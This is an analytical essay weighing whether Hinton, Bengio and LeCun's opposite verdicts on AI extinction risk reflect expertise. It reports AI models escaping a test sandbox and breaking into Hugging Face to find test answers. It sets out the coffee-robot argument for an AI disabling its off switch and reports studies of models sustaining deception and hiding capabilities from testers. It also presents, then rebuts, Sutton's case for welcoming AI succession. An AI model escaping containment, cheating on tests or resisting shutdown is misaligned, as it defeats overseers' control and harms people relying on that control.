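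Hinton's remarks make most sense on the second reading. Someone who says 1% is 99% sure that people will be fine, and Hinton thinks nobody has the evidence for that. That is a good reason to reject confident reassurance, including LeCun's "zero concerns", but it isn't a reason to choose 10% over 3% or 40%.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less even-handed. They list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as that people who become AI researchers tend to already believe AI will change the world. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, because they think those who want to restrict AI development should have to justify their figures. That isn't evidence that the risk is low, though it may be good politics. They also claim that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay reasonably asked how they could know this if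 nobody can forecast AI extinction.

### When equals contradict each other

The argument from disagreement is that advancing deep learning doesn't give people reliable judgment about catastrophe. If it did, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who advanced it about equally, should mostly agree. But Hinton and Bengio think AI might destroy humanity, and LeCun isn't worried.

How strong this is depends on what "reliable" means. Treat the question as having a yes-or-no answer, and suppose that each of three experts independently has the same chance r of getting it right. The chance that they split two against one is

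3 × r × (1 − r).

If three experts independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 90% of the time, they will split 27% of the time. Three people tossing coins will split 75% of the time. Since a split is almost three times as likely from the coin-tossers, it is evidence that the three are not highly reliable. But experts who are right 70% of the time split 63% of the time, so a single split is almost no evidence against their being moderately reliable.

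Experts in mature fields also disagree about unsettled questions, but this supports the pioneers' claim to expertise less than it may seem. Astronomers who measure the universe's expansion using nearby stars and supernovae get a rate about 9% higher than those who use the oldest light in the sky. This doesn't discredit astronomers, who agree that the universe is expanding, differ over a narrow range and know roughly which measurements would settle the matter. Disagreement about AI is much wider. Lohn cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the risk of existential catastrophe 250 times as high as a group of sceptics did.

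Croce's account of expertise also gives the pioneers some protection, because it defines experts by their ability to advance a domain, and people with that ability can still make mistakes. LeCun could be completely wrong about extinction and still be an expert. But Croce also says that experts advance a domain by offering *true* answers to disputed questions. The pioneers disagree about the main question, and at least one side's answer is badly wrong. A wrong answer doesn't prove that someone lacks the ability, but nobody can yet tell which answers about AI catastrophe are true, so nobody can show that they have it.

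The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The piece instead treats the split among the three laureates as a sign that AI is an immature field. By contrast, almost every scientist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked global catastrophe.

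MIRI accepts that immaturity usually makes a technology safer. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding in detail how it works. AI developers, however, grow their systems by training them, and can make them more powerful without understanding what goes on inside. MIRI compares this to physicists somehow growing bigger and bigger bombs while still arguing about why they explode.

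This seems right about the danger of powerful systems that nobody understands, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project is unfair to AI researchers. Whether a nuclear war would be terrible depends on the effects of a weapon. The dispute between Hinton and LeCun is closer to the question of how likely such a war is, and experts on nuclear weapons have never agreed about that. The split may also exist because the answer depends heavily on what companies and governments do, in which case people would go on disagreeing even if the science of neural networks were fully mature.

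All three have the Turing Award and they still disagree, so the award isn't a way to pick out reliable judges. Their disagreement shows only that the public can't find the expert by looking at who built the technology. It doesn't show that nobody is an expert, since one of the three might be an expert for some other reason.

### A layperson and two experts

Goldman described the public's difficulty in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A layperson hears two apparent experts contradict each other and wants to know which to believe. She can't simply check their reasons, because those reasons rest on claims that only specialists can assess. MIRI's advice that readers weigh the arguments for themselves is sound for those who can, but Goldman's layperson by definition can't do this very well.

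Goldman thought that a layperson could still find some evidence. She can watch the experts argue and notice whether one answers the other's objections. She can also ask what other experts think, how people who assess experts rate the two, whether either has an interest in the answer, and how often each has been right before. Here the credentials are equal, and most Newsnight viewers could not examine the pioneers' interests and past forecasts closely enough. Most people can then only count the pioneers on each side, and two of the three are worried.

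Goldman warns that additional people holding a view add evidence for it only if they are to some degree independent. His example is a community whose members uncritically believe whatever their leader believes. Once we know the leader's opinion, learning that a thousand followers share it gives us no further evidence, because they would share it whether it was true or false.

The effect is easy to calculate with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Suppose that a layperson starts by giving AI catastrophe a 5% chance. Her odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose also that each pioneer would warn her 75% of the time if catastrophe were coming and 25% of the time if it weren't. A warning is then three times as likely if the danger is real, so it multiplies her odds by 3, and a denial divides them by 3. If Hinton and Bengio reached their views independently,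 her new odds are

1/19 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 = 3/19,

which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14%. If Bengio merely repeats Hinton, there is really only one warning, and LeCun's denial cancels it:

1/19 × 3 × 1/3 = 1/19,

which is the 5% she started with.

Hinton's and Bengio's opinions are probably partly independent. Bengio raised his estimate of the danger partly because of Hinton's argument that copies of a network can share what they learn, but he also compared ChatGPT and GPT-4 for himself, and he can spot a bad argument about neural networks. Suppose he would accept Hinton's case 90% of the time if it were sound and 45% of the time if it weren't. His agreement then multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 3, and the layperson's probability ends up at 2/21, or about 9.5%. People who talk to each other can still add evidence if they would have objected to a mistake.

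Hinton's own figure may not be independent either. MIRI reports that he personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 50%, far higher than the 10% to 20% he gave the Guardian. If both figures are accurate, he has presumably lowered the public one to allow for people who disagree with him. Anyone who averages the public figure with LeCun's view would then be counting the sceptics twice.

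Larger groups have the same weakness. More than 300 AI scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but their signatures are 300 separate pieces of evidence only if each scientist reached that view independently. Narayanan and Kapoor say that combining many forecasts in a survey needn't improve them, because the forecasters may share the same biases. They also suspect that the figures from one well-known forecasting exercise will anchor the guesses in the next, so estimates could converge even if nobody has learned anything.

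The 3 is the least certain number in the calculation. It is how many times more often the pioneers warn when the danger is real than when it isn't, and without feedback nobody knows its true value. If it is really 1, because they would say the same things either way, the layperson stays at 5% however many of them she asks. If it is 10, two independent warnings and a denial take her to about 34%. The starting figure of 5% is also invented, and someone who began at 1% would end at only about 3% with the original factor of 3. People can use the calculation to decide how much to change their minds only if they already know how good the experts are.

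### Better and worse opinions without experts

Even if nobody is an expert on AI catastrophe, some opinions about it are better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they write that forecasters have nothing that makes their hunches more credible than "yours or ours or anyone else's". Someone who has seen three faces of Lohn's die can rule out answers that someone who has seen none can't, although neither knows the true odds. Non-experts can also catch some mistakes. For example, it is contradictory to think extinction is more likely by 2030 than by 2050, because extinction by 2030 is also extinction by 2050.

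Physicians who meet a disease that is new to them may not be able to say how it will end, but they can often see that it isn't one they know. Kahneman and Klein count this ability to recognise a strange case as a mark of real expertise. People who build AI systems might have the same ability. When agents do something that no one trained them to do, a person who has trained many models should be better than a layperson at telling a familiar bug from something new.

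The world also now provides some feedback. Hinton told the Guardian that groups of AIs running out of control and learning to communicate with each other had been pure fantasy a few years ago, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had made them real. Experiments help too. Lohn cites one study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and another in which they advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. He thinks such studies are starting to replace ignorance with measurable probabilities, though most of the work remains. The nuclear study, for example, can't show how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to an AI.

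Still, this feedback shows only what current agents do, not whether people could stop a much more capable one. It is also too ambiguous to correct anybody. After the break-in, Hinton became more worried and LeCun blamed the sandboxes, so the same event strengthened both men's existing views.

Worse, feedback can be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Each correct prediction made him more confident in his skill. An AI company could make a similar mistake if, as Bengio fears, training teaches its models to pass safety checks without making them safe. Its staff would see better results every month and grow more confident without good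 reason.

Feedback works best when people say beforehand what they expect. Despite their doubts about extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting AI milestones is worth doing, because the answers come soon enough to show who is good at it. If Hinton and LeCun each predicted how many break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would happen in 2027, readers would know by the end of that year which of them understood the agents better, but would still know very little about which of them was right about extinction.

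## Why the pioneers reach opposite verdicts

LeCun and Hinton agree on more than their verdicts suggest. The New Statesman quoted LeCun in June 2023 as having "no doubt" that superhuman AI will exist one day. When Hinton proposed in 2025 that developers give AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it would care about people, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years. They differ on questions such as how these machines will come about and how hard they will be to control. A lifetime of building neural networks ought to help with some of these questions, but not all of them are about neural networks.

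### The road to superhuman machines

LeCun expects language models to fall short because text carries so little of what people know. In 2024 he compared what the largest models read with what a small child sees. The models had trained on about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words), which take up roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry about 10 bytes a second each:

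16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on. He argues that a machine that learns only from text will lack the understanding of the physical world that babies and animals have, however large its developers make it. The comparison is suggestive, but most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier, and children born blind grow up to reason as well as anyone else.

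LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. At its centre is a world model, a network that predicts what would follow from an action. It predicts in abstract terms, so it might work out that a falling cup will hit the floor without predicting every pixel of the video. To act, the machine considers a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the states s₁, s₂ and so on that would result, and adds up a cost C for each state:

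total cost = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

In LeCun's design, the system adjusts its planned actions until their total predicted cost is as low as it can get, takes the first step, observes the result and plans again. Engineers fix one part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, and learning can't change it. The other part comes from a second network, the critic, which learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost. Engineers could, for example, give a kitchen robot a large intrinsic cost for any state in which a knife moves quickly near a person, and the robot would then reject plans that it expected to lead there. This is what LeCun means by hard-wired objectives. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which he describes as AI for the physical world.

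Bengio doubts that anyone can write the objectives well enough. He told the New Statesman that in deep learning "it's very difficult to write a reward function that does exactly what you want", and that the AI generally finds loopholes. A little arithmetic shows why this might also apply to LeCun's machine, which judges plans by its own predictions. Suppose that a robot considers 500 plans that would finish a job quickly but hurt somebody, and that its world model independently fails to see the harm in 1% of them. The chance that at least one harmful plan looks safe is

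1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

If the harmful plans are also the quickest, the robot will choose one whose harm its world model failed to predict. Nobody has tampered with its objectives, and the plan satisfies them according to that model. A more powerful search would consider more plans and so find more whose harm the model misses.

LeCun would make AI safe by giving it the right goals, while Bengio's Scientist AI has no goals. Experiments could help settle this design dispute, and both men are well qualified to take part in it.

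Hinton told the New Statesman that his dispute with LeCun comes down to whether ChatGPT understands what it says, and he thinks it does. He also rejects LeCun's idea that a machine has to act on the physical world to understand it. That would be "awfully tough on astrophysicists", he said, since they can't act on black holes.

Hinton and Bengio also take seriously the possibility that progress will suddenly speed up. In September 2026 they co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Chan, Winter and colleagues. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Suppose the first such system takes 12 months to produce its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the last. The waits are 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and the total stays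 under 24 months however many generations follow. But if each round also requires twice as much research as the one before, the two effects cancel and every generation takes 12 months.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and whether there are enough chips to test them. Economists study the first question, and knowing how to train a network doesn't answer it. Chan and colleagues include an economist, Anton Korinek, and a philosopher, Hilary Greaves, alongside researchers who build AI.

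Builders' expertise is most useful for judging whether language models will lead to superhuman AI, yet they disagree about that too. They are forecasting research that nobody has done, and each one's forecast favours the approach he has spent years on. Some evidence has since gone against LeCun. In September 2026 Bengio could point to agents that had carried out plans lasting days or weeks, according to 董, and these were built on the language models that LeCun considers a detour. LeCun may still be right about robots. But even if he is right about language models too, a slower arrival of superhuman AI would give people more time to prepare without making it safe, so his "zero concerns" need some other support.

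### Whether a machine with goals would want control

Part of that support comes from biology. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that people fear AI because they confuse intelligence with a will to dominate. They argued that evolution gave that will to social animals such as chimpanzees and humans, but engineers needn't give it to a machine. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are clever, live mostly alone and show no interest in dominating others.

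This seems roughly right, though a biologist would be a better judge of it than a computer scientist. However, people have pushed orangutans towards extinction without wanting to dominate them. They wanted timber and land for palm oil.

Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*, made a similar point in an exchange with LeCun on Facebook that year. He described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, but which somebody might switch off first. Suppose it scores 1 for bringing the coffee and 0 otherwise, and the chance of being switched off is p. Its expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot an instinct for survival.

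This is the simplest form of instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would have the same basic drives, including a drive to resist changes to those goals, and Bostrom later named the idea.

In the Facebook exchange, Bengio asked LeCun for his response to Russell. LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that engineers would have to be very stupid to leave out safeguards. One such safeguard is a penalty, c, for disabling the switch. If delivering the coffee scores 1 and p is the probability that someone switches the robot off first, the robot scores 1 − c if it disables the switch and expects 1 − p if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch alone when c is larger than p. A penalty of 1 would always be enough, because no probability is greater than 1.

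That works for a single errand. But suppose the robot has to fetch coffee every day for 1,000 days, with a 1% chance each day that somebody switches it off for good. It would deliver about 99 coffees on average if it left the switch alone, and 1,000 if it disabled the switch. To deter it, the designers would need a penalty of more than 900, so the penalty of 1 that worked in tests on single errands would make almost no difference. Bengio's recent worry is of this kind. According to 董, he said the danger would become worse if agents kept getting better at long-term strategy.

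These calculations are simple enough to check without building AI, but they describe an ideal agent, which real systems may not resemble. In 2021 Alex Turner, who later worked on safety at Google DeepMind, published a more general proof with colleagues. In a simplified version, a machine that is off leads to one outcome, and a machine that stays on can bring about any of nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, staying on is the best choice for nine goals in ten. Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as evidence about trained networks, because it covers only agents that have found the best possible strategy.

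The important question, then, is whether training produces something that searches for good strategies, and builders do know things about this that others don't. Bengio argues that it does, approximately. The rewards that shape a model stop when training ends, but the model keeps acting as if they continued. A larger model with more training searches better, so he suggests predicting what future agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. By the same reasoning, agents whose goals overlap have a reason to communicate and work together.

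The leap from "approximately" to "rational" is the weakest part of Bengio's argument. He says that models pick up habits from the human writing they imitate, in which self-preservation is a common theme. A model that resists replacement might therefore be copying a familiar story rather than calculating. Resistance that comes from copying should fade if developers remove such stories from the training text, while resistance that comes from calculation should persist and grow stronger as models become more capable. Bengio thinks both contribute, which may well be true but makes his account harder to test.

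Hinton concedes some of this uncertainty. When the New Statesman's interviewer suggested that he was attributing motives to AI models, he agreed that nobody knows the motives of existing systems, if they have any. He still thinks they will seek more control to achieve the goals people set them. By February 2026 Bengio was saying that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that evidence for them was now appearing, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports. He meant early signs of deception, cheating and models' awareness of their own situation. These signs support his case better than the theorem does because they come from real systems, but they don't show that those systems want control over people.

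LeCun is right that nobody has to build a will to dominate into AI, but this does little to justify his lack of alarm, because Russell's argument doesn't depend on AI having one. The better defence of his view is that engineers will notice bad behaviour early and correct it.

### Whether people get a second try

LeCun made that defence in the exchange with Russell too. He said competent engineers would include a way to add terms to a machine's objectives whenever it did something bad that nobody had foreseen, much as education and laws add to the instincts people are born with. In April 2023 he called an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily". His comparison of AI with turbojets, which engineers made safe over decades, relies on the same confidence that people can correct problems as they arise.

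The risk in learning this way depends on two numbers. Suppose that engineers need to learn from n serious failures before AI is safe, and that each failure has a chance f of being one from which humanity can't recover. The chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If f, the chance that people don't get through a given failure, is 0.1%, they have a 98% chance of getting through 20 failures. If f is 5%, that chance falls to about 36%. For jet engines f is zero, and LeCun reasons as though it will be nearly zero for AI as well. He expects machines to become as clever as a rat, then a cat, and only later a person, so the early failures would come from weak machines that anybody can switch off.

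Hinton thinks people won't be able to switch AI off. He told the New Statesman that they will depend on it completely by the time they want to, and that machines, "if they've got any sense", won't reveal how much smarter than people they have become. The second claim matters more for LeCun's method, because engineers can't correct a failure they haven't noticed. The presenter of a World Economic Forum podcast reminded Bengio that he had compared developing AI to driving up a mountain road in fog, in the hope of a prize at the top. A driver can keep correcting his steering only if he can see the edge of the road. According to Transformer, the International AI Safety Report warns that testing models before release is becoming harder because they are increasingly aware of being studied.

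LeCun's gradual path also depends on his view of how the technology will develop. If each generation of AI halves the time to the next, as in the example above, the first takes a year and the fifth about three weeks. Engineers might have time to learn from a rat-level system but not from those that follow a cat-level one. So LeCun's premises support each other, and anyone who doubts the first has reason to doubt the gradual path too.

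Builders know from experience that repeated correction works, because that is how they got neural networks to work. But the failures they corrected wasted only a few days of computing. People who run nuclear power stations or handle dangerous viruses have had to work where a single failure could be disastrous, and they might be better judges of how far to trust correction to prevent an AI catastrophe.

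### One break-in, several readings

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the pioneers a chance to apply their premises to the same event. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of the models escaped the closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

LeCun blamed the sandboxes for the OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach and told Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." Bengio called the breach "deeply concerning" and a wake-up call, according to The Indian Express's *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) described that summer's incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. His view that the agents had pursued goals nobody specified seems to flatly contradict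 LeCun's. Hinton told the Guardian that the breach was something that had been fantasy a few years before.

Security specialists mostly agree with LeCun about the cause. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the internet altogether, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University attributed the incident to OpenAI being "maybe a little sloppy". 董 reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, also blamed weak isolation and rejected the idea of an inner drive towards autonomy. LeCun has a point when he says that the models did as they were asked, since OpenAI had told them to find complex routes of attack and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

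However, the agents had been asked to hack in a test, and nobody had asked them to hack Hugging Face. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus was somewhat reassured that the system hadn't invented a goal for itself and was only trying to cheat on a test, though he still considered the incident a wake-up call. But instrumental convergence predicts that a system will pursue even a goal it was given by whatever means work, including some its makers never considered. Agents that break into a company to do better on a test fit that prediction well. So even if LeCun's description of the incident is accurate, it is compatible with the theory he rejects.

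Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objected to Bengio's wording for another reason. She thinks blaming a "reckless" agent distracts from the company that designed it and failed to contain it. People who think the model chose to misbehave will look to technical research for a solution, while people who think the company was careless will demand testing before release, incident reports and liability for harm. Bengio would probably accept most of those demands, since he says his wording isn't meant to excuse developers, but he and Dignum disagree about whether they would be enough.

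If LeCun is right, companies that isolate their tests properly will stop having such incidents. Bengio expects misbehaviour to grow more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them. Isolation only works for tests, though. An agent that answers emails or books flights has to be connected to the world to be useful, so even perfect sandboxes would leave open how it behaves with customers. Security specialists know how to build the sandbox, but people who train models know more about how an agent will behave outside it.

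### Whether succession would be a catastrophe

Unlike everyone else discussed so far, Richard Sutton does not assume that machines taking over would be bad. He and Andrew Barto, who worked with Hinton and Bengio on the paper about an intelligence explosion, shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing reinforcement learning. In a 2023 talk on what he called AI succession, Sutton argued that people should prepare for machines to succeed them and should welcome it.

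Sutton argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that control will inevitably pass to AI or to people enhanced by AI. He reasoned that humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world, so nobody can decide for everyone to stop developing AI. He said researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to see these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

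By this report's definition, permanent loss of human control is an AI catastrophe, so Sutton predicts one, but he denies that it has to be bad. His case shows how little the technical premises determine the verdict. He agrees with LeCun that language models are the wrong approach and with Hinton that machines are likely to end up in charge, but he isn't alarmed.

Sutton's work on reinforcement learning gives him some authority on whether machines will surpass people, but not on whether the most intelligent always gain power or whether people ought to welcome their successors. The claim about power concerns politics and history, and it is doubtful, since the most intelligent people in a country rarely run it. As for welcoming successors, parents hope that their children will outlive them, but they also hope that their children will be happy and decent. Sutton's four-step argument does not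 show that the most powerful machines would be happy or would treat the remaining people well.

Hinton starts from a similar premise. "I don't think there is anything special about people, other than to other people," he said at Cambridge in 2023, and he suggested that humans may be a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence. But when the New Statesman asked what stopped him from believing in a takeover emotionally, he said it was too awful. He and Sutton could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to welcome a takeover.

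### Which claim needs the evidence

LeCun and Hinton also disagree about which side has to prove its case. LeCun treats the idea that AI could cause extinction as a wild claim that its proponents have to justify. Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, told the New Statesman that people who dismiss the risk "need to make more precise arguments" for why AI systems are safe.

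Both positions can sound like common sense because each relies on a different set of comparable cases. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. A standard rule estimates the chance of something that hasn't happened in n trials as 1 / (n + 2), which gives a risk of extinction of about 0.03% per century. But people didn't share the planet with anything more intelligent than themselves in any of those centuries. Hinton compares people with the Neanderthals, who died out after a slightly better form of intelligence arrived, and that comparison makes survival the surprising outcome. Training neural networks doesn't teach anyone which comparison to use, although a builder might know whether a given AI system is more like a tool or more like a new species.

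The Forecasting Research Institute found this kind of disagreement when it brought together 22 people to argue about AI risk in April and May 2023. It published the results the following year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The pioneers did not take part. One group, specialists in AI and other threats to humanity, was worried about AI. The other group was not, and consisted mostly of superforecasters, people with measured records of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. The two groups read each other's best material and argued with a moderator present. The specialists spent a median of 31 hours on this and the superforecasters 80.

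Neither group changed its estimate much. The worried group initially put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a collapse of similar scale before 2100 at 25%, and finished at 20%. The sceptics went from 0.1% to 0.12%. The starting estimates are 250 times apart, which is presumably the gap that Lohn cites.

The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. They paired worried participants with sceptics, and the average gap within a pair was 22.7 percentage points. The most informative question was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap by an expected 1.2 points, about a twentieth.

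Arithmetic explains some of this. Suppose that a pessimist at 20% and an optimist at 0.12% both think that the evaluators have a 50% chance of finding these abilities. The pessimist would go up to 30% if they did and down to 10% if they didn't. The optimist would go to 0.18% or 0.06%. The gap would then be 29.82 points or 9.94 points, which averages 19.88, the same as the original gap. Either result moves both sides in the same direction. An event can be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree beforehand about how likely it is, and these two groups expected similar things of the next few years. They disagreed about the longer run. The sceptics thought that human-level AI would take longer, partly because robots would have to learn to do physical work, and many doubted that language models were enough.

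The organisers traced much of the remaining disagreement to the burden of proof. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether extinction or survival was the extraordinary claim. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common these views are. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the exercise as a test of the limits of such collaborations. The study doesn't show what the pioneers think, but LeCun sounds much like the sceptics, and his and Hinton's opposite reactions to the break-in at Hugging Face are what we would expect from it.

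### Employers, money and reluctance

LeCun also attributes the disagreement to his opponents' motives. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism. This philosophical movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid a lot of attention to AI risk. He called it "super toxic" and said that its followers in AI companies suffer from paranoia. He considers Dario Amodei "completely deluded" and pointed out that Amodei's sister is married to a founder of Open Philanthropy, which has funded work on AI risk.

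LeCun also worries about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals, more than he worries about extinction, according to De Agostini. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had gone further in 2023, when he said that big technology companies were lying about AI risks to shut down competition. Hinton replied that his own resignation from Google didn't fit Ng's account. LeCun didn't accuse the companies of lying. He said that some of the leaders were genuinely worried but had an "unwarranted superiority complex", so they thought it acceptable for them to build AI but not for anyone else, as VentureBeat reported.

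LeCun's two complaints about the companies are hard to reconcile. If telling the public that AI could kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", as he told Forlini, it is an odd thing for a self-interested company to do. The simpler explanation is that at least some of the companies' leaders believe what they say, as LeCun himself thought in 2023, though the companies may instead hope that strict rules will be worth the bad publicity.

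The same suspicion applies to LeCun. In 2023 he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and so had a reason to oppose rules that might restrict this. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was saying at the time that superintelligence was not close. LeCun now has a company that is betting language models will reach their limits. If they lead to superhuman machines instead, he will have been wrong and his company may fail. Strict rules would also be harder on a new company than on OpenAI.

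Bengio has interests too. *"Godfather" of AI calls out latest models for lying to users* reports that his organisation, LawZero, launched with nearly $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and that many of his donors subscribe to effective altruism. LawZero exists to make AI safe, so it needs people to believe that AI is dangerous. Hinton has no employer to please, but his warnings about AI have made him far more famous than his research did.

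Checking which came first can help test whether a financial interest explains a view. LeCun was calm about AI in 2019, six years before he left Meta, and his 2022 paper set out the programme his current company follows, so that company can't have caused either view. But he already worked for Meta when he first played down the danger, so Meta may have influenced him. Bengio's alarm began in early 2023, about two years before LawZero, and Hinton gave up a job at Google to voice his. On this evidence, money explains Bengio's and Hinton's warnings less well than it might explain LeCun's reassurance. But people also tend to hold true beliefs that benefit them, and LeCun might have reached the same view as a professor with no outside income.

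Bengio says that he used to make the arguments LeCun makes now, and in a 2017 talk he told his audience to set aside their fears. ChatGPT changed his mind. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he said that the systems he was playing with would have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier. He said the change was painful because he had always thought of AI as a good thing (Bend Bulletin, *AI deceives to survive. Does anybody care?*, 2025), and he told the BBC in 2023 that he felt lost over his life's work. This fits his explanation that he ignored the danger for so long because he needed to believe in the work he loved. People seldom talk themselves into a belief that makes them miserable about their career, so his change of mind is better evidence about the risk than his earlier calm.

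Fear can distort judgment as well. Bengio has written that AI risk keeps him up at night, especially when he thinks about his grandson. Love for a grandchild is a good reason to examine a danger one has been avoiding, but it isn't evidence of how large the danger is, and someone who feels guilty about having looked away may overcorrect. LeCun may be partly right to talk of paranoia. Forlini reports that some staff at AI companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work would do serious harm. But they would also be distressed if they were right about the danger, so their distress isn't evidence that they are wrong.

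All three men may also have learned to trust their own judgement during their long and successful defence of neural networks. The New Statesman observed that Hinton learned to trust his intuition in the years when people ignored him, and in 2023 his intuition was "we're toast". LeCun went through the same experience but had the opposite intuition. A person who has once been right against nearly everybody has less reason than most to change his mind when others disagree, and both sides of this dispute include such people.

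LeCun has suggested judging Hinton by a different standard, how long he has thought about the risks. When Hinton began to speak out in 2023, LeCun wrote that "Geoff only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago". That was a fair reason to give Hinton's first warnings less weight, regardless of what he had built. By the same standard, LeCun's years of thinking about hard-wired objectives count in his favour, and the years that Russell and the safety researchers LeCun dismisses have spent on how such objectives fail count in theirs.

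## How well AI researchers have forecast AI

People who build AI have been predicting its progress for years, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so these predictions are the closest thing to a test of whether skill in building AI helps people foresee what it will do. If builders can't predict AI's progress better than other people can, they probably can't predict its effects on humanity better either.

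### What the pioneers predicted

Hinton made his best-known forecast at a conference in Toronto in November 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten.

The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hospitals use AI software, for example to flag urgent scans, but radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take legal responsibility for them. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

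That is a fair defence of what he believed about neural networks, but not of the advice to stop training people, which depended on how hospitals, insurers and courts behave. Hospitals that had taken the advice would now be short of doctors.

Hinton's radiology forecast was too optimistic about one narrow skill, but a year earlier he had probably been too cautious about machine intelligence in general. In 2015 he suggested that AI wouldn't match the brain until at least 2070, according to the New Statesman. That forecast could still come true, but he has since abandoned it as far too cautious.

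LeCun has made firmer claims about what language models would never do. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he imagined putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, even a "GPT-5000". By the spring of 2023, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly saying that the object would move. LeCun can still say that a right answer isn't understanding, but his argument was that text doesn't contain the information.

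In 2023 he also gave a mathematical reason for thinking language models doomed. They write one token at a time, and he supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the chance of a fatal error at each token is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens comes out right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. On this reasoning, models should fail at long tasks. But in May 2026 METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. If such a task takes 50,000 tokens (an invented figure), the same calculation implies that the model makes a fatal error only about once in 220,000 tokens. The model much more likely makes frequent errors and then notices and fixes them, a possibility the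 calculation leaves out.

Bengio also expected slower progress than there has been. In a 2017 TED talk he said that "we are still very, very far from a machine" that masters the world as well as a two-year-old. That claim is hard to score because two-year-olds are still better than machines at some things. He gave a clearer example in 2023, when he told the New Statesman that he hadn't expected a machine to pass the Turing test "for decades". In that test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. The researchers had told the model to play a particular kind of person.

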